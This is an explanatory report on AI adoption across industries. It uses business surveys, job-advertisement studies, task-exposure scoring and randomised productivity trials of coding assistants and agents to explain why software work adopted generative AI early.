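Company surveys count businesses that use AI whether or not they advertise for AI skills. The largest regular one in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, reports Census Bureau figures showing that 39.7% of information businesses and 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses.

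The information sector therefore comes first in both the survey and the advertisements, but its lead is larger in the advertisements. Information employers ask for AI skills about two and a half times as often as financial employers, but they are only about a sixth more likely to use AI. One explanation is that banks and insurers buy finished products, while many information companies hire people to make them. The difference also arises partly because the survey counts a bank where one department uses a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its whole call centre around one.

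The two sources disagree more further down the ranking. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives national results from a special set of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to the survey starting in November 2025. Information, professional services, education and finance lead in AI use by a wide margin, and agriculture, transportation and construction trail. Yet education employers ask for AI skills slightly less often than the average employer. A tutoring company, for example, does not need to mention AI in a job advertisement just because its teachers write worksheets with ChatGPT.

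Manufacturing shows the reverse pattern, ranking fourth of 15 for AI skills in advertisements but in the lower half for AI use. The survey gives a ten-person machine shop the same weight as a car maker, while the advertisements come disproportionately from large manufacturers with research departments. One example, from Gulati and colleagues' paper, is the drug company Lilly's search for a generative AI designer.

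Larger firms are more likely to use AI in every sector. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50% to 60%. Studies of large public companies, such as Gulati and colleagues', therefore describe the part of the economy where adoption is highest.

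The survey cannot show a clean trend over several years because its question changed. In autumn 2023, when the question covered only producing goods or services, 3.8% of US businesses and 13.8% of information businesses were using AI (U.S. Census Bureau, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, 2023). In November 2025 the Census Bureau extended the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), which brought in firms that use AI only for tasks such as bookkeeping or marketing. The information sector's rate was 3.6 times the national rate in 2023 and twice the national rate in 2026. Some of that narrowing may be real, but the broader question would have narrowed the gap anyway, because firms in every sector have office work.

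European figures show a similar pattern. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 19.95% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The American figure is almost identical, but the US survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less. TechRound reports Eurostat's sector breakdown for 2023, when information and communication led with 29.4%, followed by professional services with 18.5%, and construction had 3.2%.

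The consulting firm McKinsey reports much higher rates of AI use than the Census Bureau. In its 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one function, and 79% reported regular use of generative AI. The two surveys count AI users in similar ways, so the difference must come mainly from who answers. Most businesses in a nationally representative sample like the Census Bureau's are small. McKinsey's rate is also well above the Census figure for very large firms in the leading sectors, which suggests that its respondents come disproportionately from organisations that use AI. Stanford HAI treats the results as a rough guide.

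McKinsey's survey is more useful for showing which parts of a company use AI. Technology companies reported using it most often in software engineering (58%) and IT (56%). Business, legal and professional services firms reported it most often in knowledge management (58%), which means organising and finding what a firm already knows. Consumer goods and retail companies reported it most often in marketing and sales (51%). Retailers' AI use is therefore concentrated in departments that place few of their job advertisements. This helps explain why fewer than 2% of retail advertisements ask for an AI skill, even though half of these companies use AI in marketing.

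The survey found that AI agents were far less widely used. In most functions, a majority of respondents reported not using them. Technology companies were again ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering.

### Remote work and early adoption

Companies in the same sector also differ widely. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) covers 87,032 US employers that published at least ten full-time job advertisements in the year to September 2024. Only 3.6% of them mentioned generative AI in any advertisement. On average, 0.09% of an employer's advertisements mentioned it, but at one employer in a thousand the share was about 12% or higher.

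Schubert argues that the companies that moved first had often prepared unintentionally. Remote work during the Covid-19 pandemic pushed them to invest in data systems and hire technical staff and managers, and they could draw on these when generative AI arrived. He calls this a technology ladder, in which adopting one technology makes the next one cheaper to adopt.

A simple comparison of companies with more and less remote work would not establish this. Jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that language models can help with, and some companies take up every new technology early. Schubert therefore uses an instrumental variable, which is a factor that changes how much remote work a company offers but should affect its use of generative AI in no other way. His instrument comes from competition for staff. An employer whose staff could work from home was under more pressure to let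 them if other employers in the same cities could offer it too. For each firm f, he calculates

Z_f = T_f × sum(φ_fm T_m)

where the sum runs over metropolitan areas m. T_m is the average suitability for remote work of the jobs advertised in an area, φ_fm is the share of the firm's own advertisements in that area, and T_f is the average suitability of the firm's own jobs. All three come from 2019, before the pandemic.

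Suppose two insurers have similar jobs, but one hires in a city of offices and the other in a city of factories and warehouses. The first must offer more remote work to keep its staff. If it later advertises more for generative AI and nothing else explains the difference, remote work is the likely cause. Schubert controls separately for how suitable the firm and its labour markets each are for remote work, so the estimate relies only on the combination of the two. He also controls for industry, predicted exposure to generative AI and the technology skills each firm sought in 2019.

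Ten percentage points more remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of a firm's advertisements that mentioned generative AI by 0.4 points. In a second calculation, which compares occupations within the same firm using how well each suits remote work, the same difference raised the share by 0.7 points. General enthusiasm for new technology cannot explain the second result, because it would affect the whole firm.

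The findings held up in several checks:

- Replacing the instrument with one based on local commuting times gave a similar result across firms (0.5 points). The estimate within firms was larger, at 1.1 points, but the new instrument was too weak there for the figure to be reliable.
- Leaving out the information sector and professional services halved the effect across firms, to 0.2 points, but did not reduce the effect within firms.
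- The remote hiring that the instrument predicts for 2021 and 2022 was unrelated to changes in firms' demand for AI skills between 2017 and 2019, which is evidence against a trend that began earlier.
- Leaving out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle reduced a further estimate, which compares one firm's hiring in different cities, from 0.8 to 0.5 points. Schubert describes this as a similar size, but it is a fall of more than a third, so the technology hubs account for a good part of that result.

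Schubert finds that remote work led firms to hire more computer staff, managers and people with data science and machine learning skills. Firms that already had such skills in 2019 were also more likely to turn potential uses of generative AI into job advertisements that mentioned it. In 47% of the earnings calls showing that a company had adopted generative AI, executives credited the company's earlier work in machine learning or analytics.

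He also proposes a second channel. Remote work can make coordination harder, and a company that suffers from this may automate some of the affected tasks. His model combines the two channels in one condition. Having adopted remote work makes a firm more likely to adopt generative AI if

Δc + gρD > gr

Here Δc is the saving on AI costs from reusing earlier investments, g is the amount of work generative AI can take over, and r is the productivity gained when people do that work from home. ρ is the loss of decision quality under remote work, and D is how much the work depends on good decisions. Automating a task gives up the gain from having a person do it at home, so the ladder works only when the savings and the recovered decision quality are worth more than that gain.

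Companies that later ordered staff back to the office fit this second channel. For them, ten points more remote hiring raised generative AI mentions by about 1.0 point, compared with 0.4 for other companies. But fewer than 1% of employers in the sample had such an order on record, and an order is only indirect evidence that remote work had gone badly.

The main estimate seems too large to hold as a general rule. Without the instrument, firms with ten points more remote hiring have only 0.035 points more generative AI mentions, less than a tenth of the causal estimate. Schubert concludes that firms that freely choose remote work are less inclined to adopt generative AI. That is possible, but the two confounding factors that worry him most, suitable tasks and an interest in technology, would make the simple comparison too high rather than too low.

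The average firm's remote share was 6%. If each ten-point increase in that share raised the generative AI mention rate by 0.4 points, remote work would have added about 0.24 points to the average firm's rate. That rate was only 0.09%, so the estimate implies a negative rate without remote work. The estimate must therefore either apply only to a minority of firms that responded strongly to competition for staff or be too high. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

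Like any count of advertisements, the study also misses staff who adopted the tools informally. Within those limits, it offers one reason software work came early that does not depend on how well language models write code. The effect across firms was largest in technology and in finance and business services, where much of the work could move online in 2020. The investments that followed included engineers and data specialists who could build with generative AI.

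### Developers outside technology companies

Many software developers work for companies outside technology, including about 3% whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted at banks and other lenders. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 54.5% of Gulati and colleagues' generative AI advertisements, and information technology companies placed 19.2%. Even if every advertisement from those companies was for a computer job, roughly 35% or more of all generative AI advertisements were for computer jobs in other industries.

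How Amazon is classified affects what that 35% means. If Amazon had placed all the retail advertisements and the researchers had counted it as an information technology company, that industry's share would have been 48.6% and the minimum would have dropped to about 6%. Some of the remaining industries also include technology companies, because the industry classification puts firms that design computer systems for clients under professional services. The breakdowns therefore show that generative AI hiring was mostly for computer work, but not that it had spread far beyond companies that sell technology.

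Industry still seems to matter for workers in the same occupation. In 2024, 12.3% of advertisements for computer jobs asked for an AI skill, and no other major occupational group was above 3.2%, according to the Atlanta Fed's analysis of Lightcast data. The rate for the whole information sector that year was 7.8%. If employers there asked for AI skills at the national rate for each occupation, computer jobs would have to make up at least half of the sector's advertisements to produce that figure. That is a large share for a sector that includes broadcasters, newspapers and phone companies, so information employers probably ask for AI skills more often than others do when they advertise the same job.

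## Why theory predicts that software work is exposed early

Advertisements show that computer jobs came first, but not why. Economists predict which jobs a technology will reach by breaking each job into tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models four months after ChatGPT's release. Programming scored as highly exposed, meaning that a language model could speed up much of the work. But translation and writing scored at least as high, so exposure alone can't explain why software led. The other factors are what it costs a company to use the technology and the demand for people to build AI products, which would exist even if language models could not write code.

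### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the task model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a technology can affect each one differently. According to Gulati and colleagues, it can make a worker faster at a task, take the task over entirely, or create new tasks. A coding assistant that suggests the next few lines makes a programmer faster. A tool that writes routine tests may take over that task. If her company launches a chatbot, someone has to monitor its answers, which is a new task.

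The effect on the whole job depends on how much time each task takes. Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and an AI assistant halves that time. She saves eight hours, or a fifth of her week. The model doesn't determine what happens next. She could write more code or take over a colleague's testing, or the company could employ four programmers instead of five.

New tasks also change which skills a job seems to need. In Gulati and colleagues' data, the share of social skills fell because employers added other skills, and the same could happen to programming. If five of the 20 skills in an advertisement are programming languages, programming makes up 25% of the list. Adding five skills in data privacy and checking AI output lowers that share to 20%, even if the programmer writes as much code as before. A smaller share of programming skills is therefore not evidence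 that AI has replaced programming.

### Scoring tasks for exposure

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do. It lists 19,265 tasks across about a thousand occupations. The researchers asked whether access to a language model could at least halve the time an average worker needs for a task, without a loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Human raters and GPT-4 separately labelled the work:

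- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves less than half the time or lowers the quality. Work that needs hands or a lot of personal contact belongs here.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model alone, through a chat window, can halve the time. The instructions to raters list writing and editing code here, along with translating and summarising.
- **E2, exposure through added software:** the model alone is not enough, but software built on it could halve the time, for example by searching a company's own documents.

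The raters gave tasks that need image tools a separate label, E3, which the researchers then counted as E2. They calculated three scores for each occupation from the shares of its tasks labelled E1 and E2:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

α is a lower bound because it counts only what the chat window can do. ζ is an upper bound because it assumes that someone has built all the extra software. β gives those tasks half weight, since building the software takes further investment. In most of the calculations, O*NET's "core" tasks count twice as much as its "supplemental" ones.

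In the instructions' labelled examples, prescribing antihistamines, a task for allergists, is E2 because the model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription but a doctor must make the decision. The instructions label applying theory to create new technology, a task for computer research scientists, as E1 because the model learned the theory in training. That label seems generous, since knowing the principles is only part of inventing something.

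The table scores two invented jobs, each with three core tasks and one supplemental task.

| Job | Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Write code from a specification | 2 | E1 |
| Programmer | Correct existing code | 2 | E1 |
| Programmer | Learn from company documents how an old system works | 2 | E2 |
| Programmer | Demonstrate the product to customers in person | 1 | E0 |
| Allergist | Prescribe medication | 2 | E2 |
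| Allergist | Examine patients | 2 | E0 |
| Allergist | Give injections | 2 | E0 |
| Allergist | Summarise a medical article | 1 | E1 |

The programmer's E1 tasks have a weight of 4 out of 7, so α is 57%. Adding half of the E2 task's weight gives a β of 71%, and adding all of it gives a ζ of 86%. The allergist scores 14%, 29% and 43%, close to the averages the human raters gave across all occupations (14%, 30% and 46%).

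Of the skills examined, programming had the strongest link with exposure. After allowing for the other skills, α was about 64 percentage points higher in occupations where programming matters most than in those where it doesn't matter at all. The difference for writing was 37 points. But no software occupation was among the five that human raters scored highest on α. Those were, in order, interpreters and translators (76.5%), survey researchers (75.0%), poets and creative writers (68.8%), animal scientists, and public relations specialists. GPT-4's ratings, however, put blockchain engineers in the top five.

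The α ranking is also noisy. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Each gave the label to about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed on roughly three quarters of them by chance. The correlation for ζ was much higher, at 0.65. The broad contrast between desk work and manual work is therefore more reliable than the order of individual occupations. That contrast may account for most of the 0.72 correlation between exposure scores and mention rates.

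The scores are also out of date. The raters had to assume a model that could handle only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. Updating the scores isn't straightforward, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). It describes a study in which Yin and colleagues gave the same instructions to three newer models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold depending on which model did the rating. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Their ratings of purely linguistic work were consistent, which somewhat supports the high scores for writing and perhaps for programming. Other researchers measure exposure from records of actual use instead of relying on raters' guesses.

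### When a company adopts

Exposure covers the time a tool could save but not the cost of using it. A simple adoption condition includes both. A company gains from adopting if

N × s > T + R + N × v

Here N is the number of tasks, s is the value of the time saved on each, T is the cost of the tools, R is the cost of reorganising work around them, and v is the cost of checking each result.

Suppose a software company and a law firm each have 10,000 suitable tasks a year, and tools and reorganisation would cost each of them $100,000. AI saves $20 on each programming task and checking costs $5, so the software company gains $150,000 and adopts. AI saves $60 on each legal task, but a lawyer has to look up every case the model cites, which costs $55. The law firm gains only $50,000 and doesn't adopt, although AI saves three times as much on each legal task before checking.

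*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) also compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. It predicts that companies will automate in some cases where they can't afford to verify, because competitors are doing the same. The condition above leaves this out. A company whose customers bear the cost of its mistakes may skip verification and adopt earlier than the condition implies.

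### Why software meets the condition early

People offer six reasons why software came first, and each affects a different part of the condition. Two concern the time saved. First, a programmer's output is text, which is what language models produce, and Eloundou and colleagues build this into their instructions to raters. Second, the models had a great deal of public code to learn from. According to notes published by dsebastien, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed in 2026 that a model's capability at a task is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Public code provides the data coverage. Training attention reflects what AI companies choose to train on, and economic value gives them a reason to choose code. The formula is a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured the four factors. But because it multiplies them, it implies that plentiful data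 is not enough. The web has far more ordinary prose than code, so the amount of data alone would not explain why software came first.

The best-supported reason is that people can run and test code, which lets a model practise during training. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that AI improves fastest at tasks where it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get an automatic score. A program with a set of tests meets all three conditions. He contrasts this with older software, which automated tasks that people could specify as exact steps.

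In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu makes a similar distinction between easy-to-learn tasks and hard-to-learn ones, which depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. He estimates AI's effect on the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving, and gets a rise in productivity of at most 0.66% over ten years. He argues that even this may be too high, because the evidence on savings comes from easy tasks. The 0.66% depends on early estimates of what AI could do, and models have improved a great deal since. But his point about easy tasks is still a reason to expect smaller gains elsewhere than in programming. Software work also includes both kinds of task, since writing a function that must pass a test is easy to learn, while deciding which product customers need is hard.

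Testing also helps the person using the tool by making its output easier to check. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI systems produced things people could verify in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short bursts of code. Longer code is harder to check, because tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for, and a person still has to read a large change before accepting it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes companies that buy AI licences before they pay for the capacity to review the output, and compares this to adding machines to a factory without adding inspectors. The argument that code is easy to check is therefore stronger for the assistants of 2022 to 2024, which completed a few lines at a time, than for agents that rewrite whole features.

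Programmers can also undo most mistakes before release. They work on a copy of the program and can return to an earlier version, so a bad suggestion wastes little more than the time they spent on it. Karpathy's condition that a model must be able to start again serves the same purpose in training. Programmers lose this protection after release, when a fault in a payment app, for example, can charge customers twice.

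Software work was also already digital, which makes it easier to reorganise. Schubert makes a similar argument about companies that had already moved work online. In software, the instructions, code and bug reports are usually in files that a tool can read. The assistant GitHub Copilot shows suggestions where the programmer is typing, and she can accept or reject them without anyone else changing how they work. By contrast, Eloundou and colleagues found that human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before a model could help.

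The last reason is that the people who build AI tools are programmers. Eloundou and colleagues expected a feedback loop in which models that can help write software make it cheaper to build further tools on top of them. Programmers probably also benefit from knowing which parts of their own work are tedious and being able to try out a prototype the same day.

The timing of these arguments weakens them as predictions. Eloundou and colleagues published early, but their scores didn't single out software. Simon Willison, a developer, quoted Karpathy's essay on his blog in November (Willison 2025), and Catalini and colleagues wrote in February 2026. By then coding assistants were in wide use, so Karpathy and Catalini's team were explaining a pattern they already knew.

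### Other exposed work

If the six reasons explain software's lead, other exposed occupations should lack some of them. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| | Software | Translation | Writing | Legal research | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is text or code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Many public examples to train on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Few |
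| Automatic test of the result | Often | No | No | No | Partly |
| Work already digital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Can fix mistakes before release | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Rarely in live chat |
| Users can build the tools | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

Translation and writing differ from software in only two rows, automatic testing and the ability to build the tools. The other four reasons help explain why software was among the exposed occupations, but not why it came ahead of these two. Translation is the harder case for any theory that predicts hiring directly from exposure. Translators have the highest α score, yet data scientists and machine learning engineers top Lightcast's list of generative AI advertisements. A publisher that starts to use machine translation may send less work to translators, many of whom are freelancers, and advertise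 no new jobs.

Eloundou and colleagues note that a model's usefulness for legal research depends on whether lawyers can trust its answers without going back to the original documents. Specialised tools that search real cases reduce the risk of wrong answers, but a lawyer who signs a filing still has reason to check the documents.

Customer support should meet the condition early despite its gaps in the table. Companies handle large numbers of similar enquiries and already record how long each takes and whether the customer comes back. Field experiments have measured gains among support agents as well as programmers. But a company that installs a support chatbot is likely to advertise for an engineer to set it up rather than for agents who know ChatGPT. Adoption in customer support can therefore appear in the data as demand for computer staff.

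The number of tasks and the effort of checking results matter in other fields too. Mathematics is among the most testable kinds of work, and GPT-4 rated every task of a mathematician as exposed, but very few people have the job. Eloundou and colleagues found that hospitals, like data processing, are highly exposed, but the Atlanta Fed found that fewer than 1% of healthcare job advertisements asked for AI skills in 2024. Doctors have to check what a model produces, and much of the exposed work needs software that connects to patient records.

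### Demand for builders and demand for users

The six reasons mostly explain why programmers would use AI. They are much less necessary for explaining why companies would hire programmers to build AI products. Eloundou and colleagues' scores suggest a separate reason for that hiring. Human raters judged that a language model alone could halve the time needed for 15% of all tasks, and that additional software would raise this share to 47%. About two thirds of the exposed tasks therefore depended on software that someone still had to write, or three quarters by GPT-4's ratings.

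A bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about customers' accounts needs someone to connect it to the account records, and would need that person even if language models were useless at programming. The bank's advertisement for that job counts towards the same total for computer jobs as an advertisement for a programmer who will only use a coding assistant.

Demand for people to build generative AI systems could by itself explain most of software's early lead. In January 2024, the leading job titles in Indeed's generative AI advertisements were mainly for people who make the technology. A hospital, an insurer and a retailer that decide to try it may each advertise first for a software engineer, regardless of how much language models can help with that engineer's own work.

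Better models could increase or reduce demand for builders. Cheaper programming makes more AI projects worth attempting, but each project may need fewer people. Models can also now do some of the work that once needed extra software. In 2023 the raters' instructions listed finding up-to-date facts on the internet and summarising documents of more than 2,000 words as E2 tasks. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so companies no longer need anyone to build separate software for these tasks.

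### How jobs spread with earlier technologies

Earlier technologies also began with skilled work in a few places. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) collected phrases that were new in influential US patents from 1976 to 2014 and used Wikipedia to select those that describe technologies. The resulting 1,286 technologies include cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning, and 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 mention at least one of them.

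Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington produced 56% of the technologies that company executives discussed most. Job advertisements mentioning a new technology were in highly educated occupations. In the year a technology emerged, an average of 57.1% of workers in the advertised occupations held a college degree, compared with 30.3% of the population. That average falls by about 0.23 percentage points a year, so it is still about 50% after 30 years.

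Kalyani and colleagues also separated jobs researching, developing or producing a technology from jobs using it, which resembles the division between builder and user roles. Geographic concentration fell by about 3.6% a year among jobs using a technology and 1.4% a year among jobs developing it. They classified jobs by looking for words such as "to design" within 15 words of the technology's name. When people checked 1,000 advertisements, this method correctly identified 63% of development jobs and 68% of user jobs. Errors of that size probably make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap between their rates of decline could be larger.

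Earlier technologies spread more slowly across types of work than across places. Their concentration fell by 1.8% a year across places and 1.6% across firms, but by only 0.7% across occupations. The 0.4% fall across industries was too small to distinguish from no change. Generative AI's early concentration in computer jobs is therefore ordinary. If it follows the same path, those jobs will remain heavily overrepresented for decades, even as it begins to appear in job advertisements for marketers and accountants.

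Generative AI may not spread as earlier technologies did, because anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT on the day it appeared, whereas companies had to buy and install many of those technologies. Kalyani and colleagues' data end in 2019, before ChatGPT's release. They warn that employers may stop naming a technology once everyone uses it, as few advertisements now ask for experience with electricity. If advertisements later mention generative AI less often, the reason could be that it has become ordinary.

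### From exposure to employment

Exposure is an early step in a sequence. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and changes in employment as separate stages. A task can be exposed in a company that never buys an AI tool. A company can also buy the tool without reassigning any tasks, or reassign many tasks and keep the same number of staff. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast adoption, and their exposure scores don't separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one.

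Once a company adopts AI, the effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, or how much more customers buy when the price falls. An elasticity of 2 means a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%. If AI halves both the programming needed for a piece of software and its price, customers have to buy twice as much to keep the same number of programmers busy.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people work, which implies a simulated workforce of about 300. Reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the lost jobs and layoffs for 8.6. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by only 0.7 points, and at 8 the rise is indistinguishable from zero. AI does about a third of the work at every elasticity, so the same amount of automation can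 eliminate many jobs or almost none, and the losses can come mainly from reduced hiring. The simulation can't show which elasticity applies to software.

Exposure scores can also reflect trends unrelated to AI. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored the same 19,265 O*NET tasks by how much they involve producing a first version of something and how much they involve judging whether it is correct. White-collar occupations that consist mainly of producing first versions have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. Employment in highly exposed occupations may therefore lag for reasons that predate ChatGPT. Eloundou and colleagues' scores are more strongly linked to weak employment growth in 2022 to 2025 than during the pandemic, but Gan concludes that his design can't establish that AI caused it.

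Some researchers find that exposure is associated with job losses. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Dominski and Lee that rescores occupations as AI improves. A ten-point rise in exposure on this index is associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. That is a very large fall for two years, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring over the same period, so AI is unlikely to account for all of it.

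Results also depend on which exposure score a researcher uses. Frank and colleagues found that scores from different teams correlate weakly, and some correlate negatively. No single score predicted the risk of unemployment well, but a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation in that risk between occupations and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained.

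## Experiments with programmers and other workers

Randomised trials with programmers, writers, consultants and business owners do not clearly show that AI helps programmers more than other workers, so a larger benefit may not be why software jobs led the hiring. These trials are the best test because chance decides who gets an AI tool. Any clear difference between the groups then comes from the tool, and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it. The biggest gain for programmers comes from one small exercise. In their ordinary work, the gains have been about the same size as those in customer support and consulting.

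### Code completion, 2022 and 2023

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first trials. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells the coding assistant they tested, GitHub Copilot. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers on the website Upwork, gave Copilot to 45 of them chosen at random, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The program had to pass 12 automatic tests, and programmers who finished faster earned more.

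Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. The averages include only the 35 people in each group who finished.

Three companies then tested Copilot on their own staff, and Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They counted pull requests, which are proposals to add finished code to a shared program.

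| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The 95% interval for the combined gain, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself, and it contributes almost two thirds of the weight in the combined figure.

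Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails. The researchers therefore used the random offer as an instrumental variable for actual use, the method Schubert applied to remote work. The 26% gain applies to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it, and the average gain across everyone who received the offer was lower.

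The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the code submitted to them. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. Accenture also abandoned another trial after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. The estimate from that trial was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

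### Experienced developers, 2025 and 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed a total of 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

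This result was unexpected. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. Employers choose tools and write job advertisements based on similar beliefs, so the gain they expected from AI in software may have influenced their hiring more than the gain they got.

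Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI also slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the models had no access to. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

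METR began a second trial in August 2025, when programmers were turning to AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

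METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One participant avoided any task that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged people as well. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. As tools improve, fewer of the people who gain most will agree to work without them, so such trials will tend to miss the largest gains.

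### Trials of coding agents

Few randomised trials of agents have reported results. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. As in earlier trials, the task was fixed and had a time limit, but here the comparison group also had AI. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

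Among the 54 students in the analysis, those who used the agent did the first task faster and more accurately. They then did much worse on questions about their own code, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations below the other students. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary.) In a second task, all the students added features to their code without the agent. The agent group did not do much better, although it had started with better code.

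In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted a coding agent two months of access to the company's agent, Claude Code. Over six months, these scientists started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so the lack of an increase in papers is weak evidence that the agent made no difference to final output.

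The control group was also free to use AI. Among participants with access to the programming tool, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. For data analysis, the figures were 42% and 35%. The trial therefore compares more AI use with less, which probably makes the effect look smaller. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its researchers reported the disappointing result along with the good one. The trial also makes it harder to compare occupations, because the people who gained from this programming tool were economists and sociologists.

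A much larger trial took place in August 2026 at an IT services company in India. According to the registered plan for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), Bennett and colleagues assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker model or stronger models. Some were sales and marketing staff with no coding skills, who all received AI. Each person had two sessions of three and a half hours to add features to a private program. The researchers have not yet published results. They left out any task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, so the trial will measure how much people gain on work that AI can't just do for them and will understate the savings on easier tasks.

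### Customer support, writing and consulting

The economist Alex Imas summarises the main studies of other work in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, which he updates as new ones appear. The best-known workplace study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covers 5,172 customer support staff at a large software company. Staff with access to an AI assistant that suggested replies during customers' chats resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour. The company gave the tool to some staff before others, but not at random, and the researchers compared the two groups over time. The result therefore depends on the assumption that both groups' productivity would have changed similarly without the tool.

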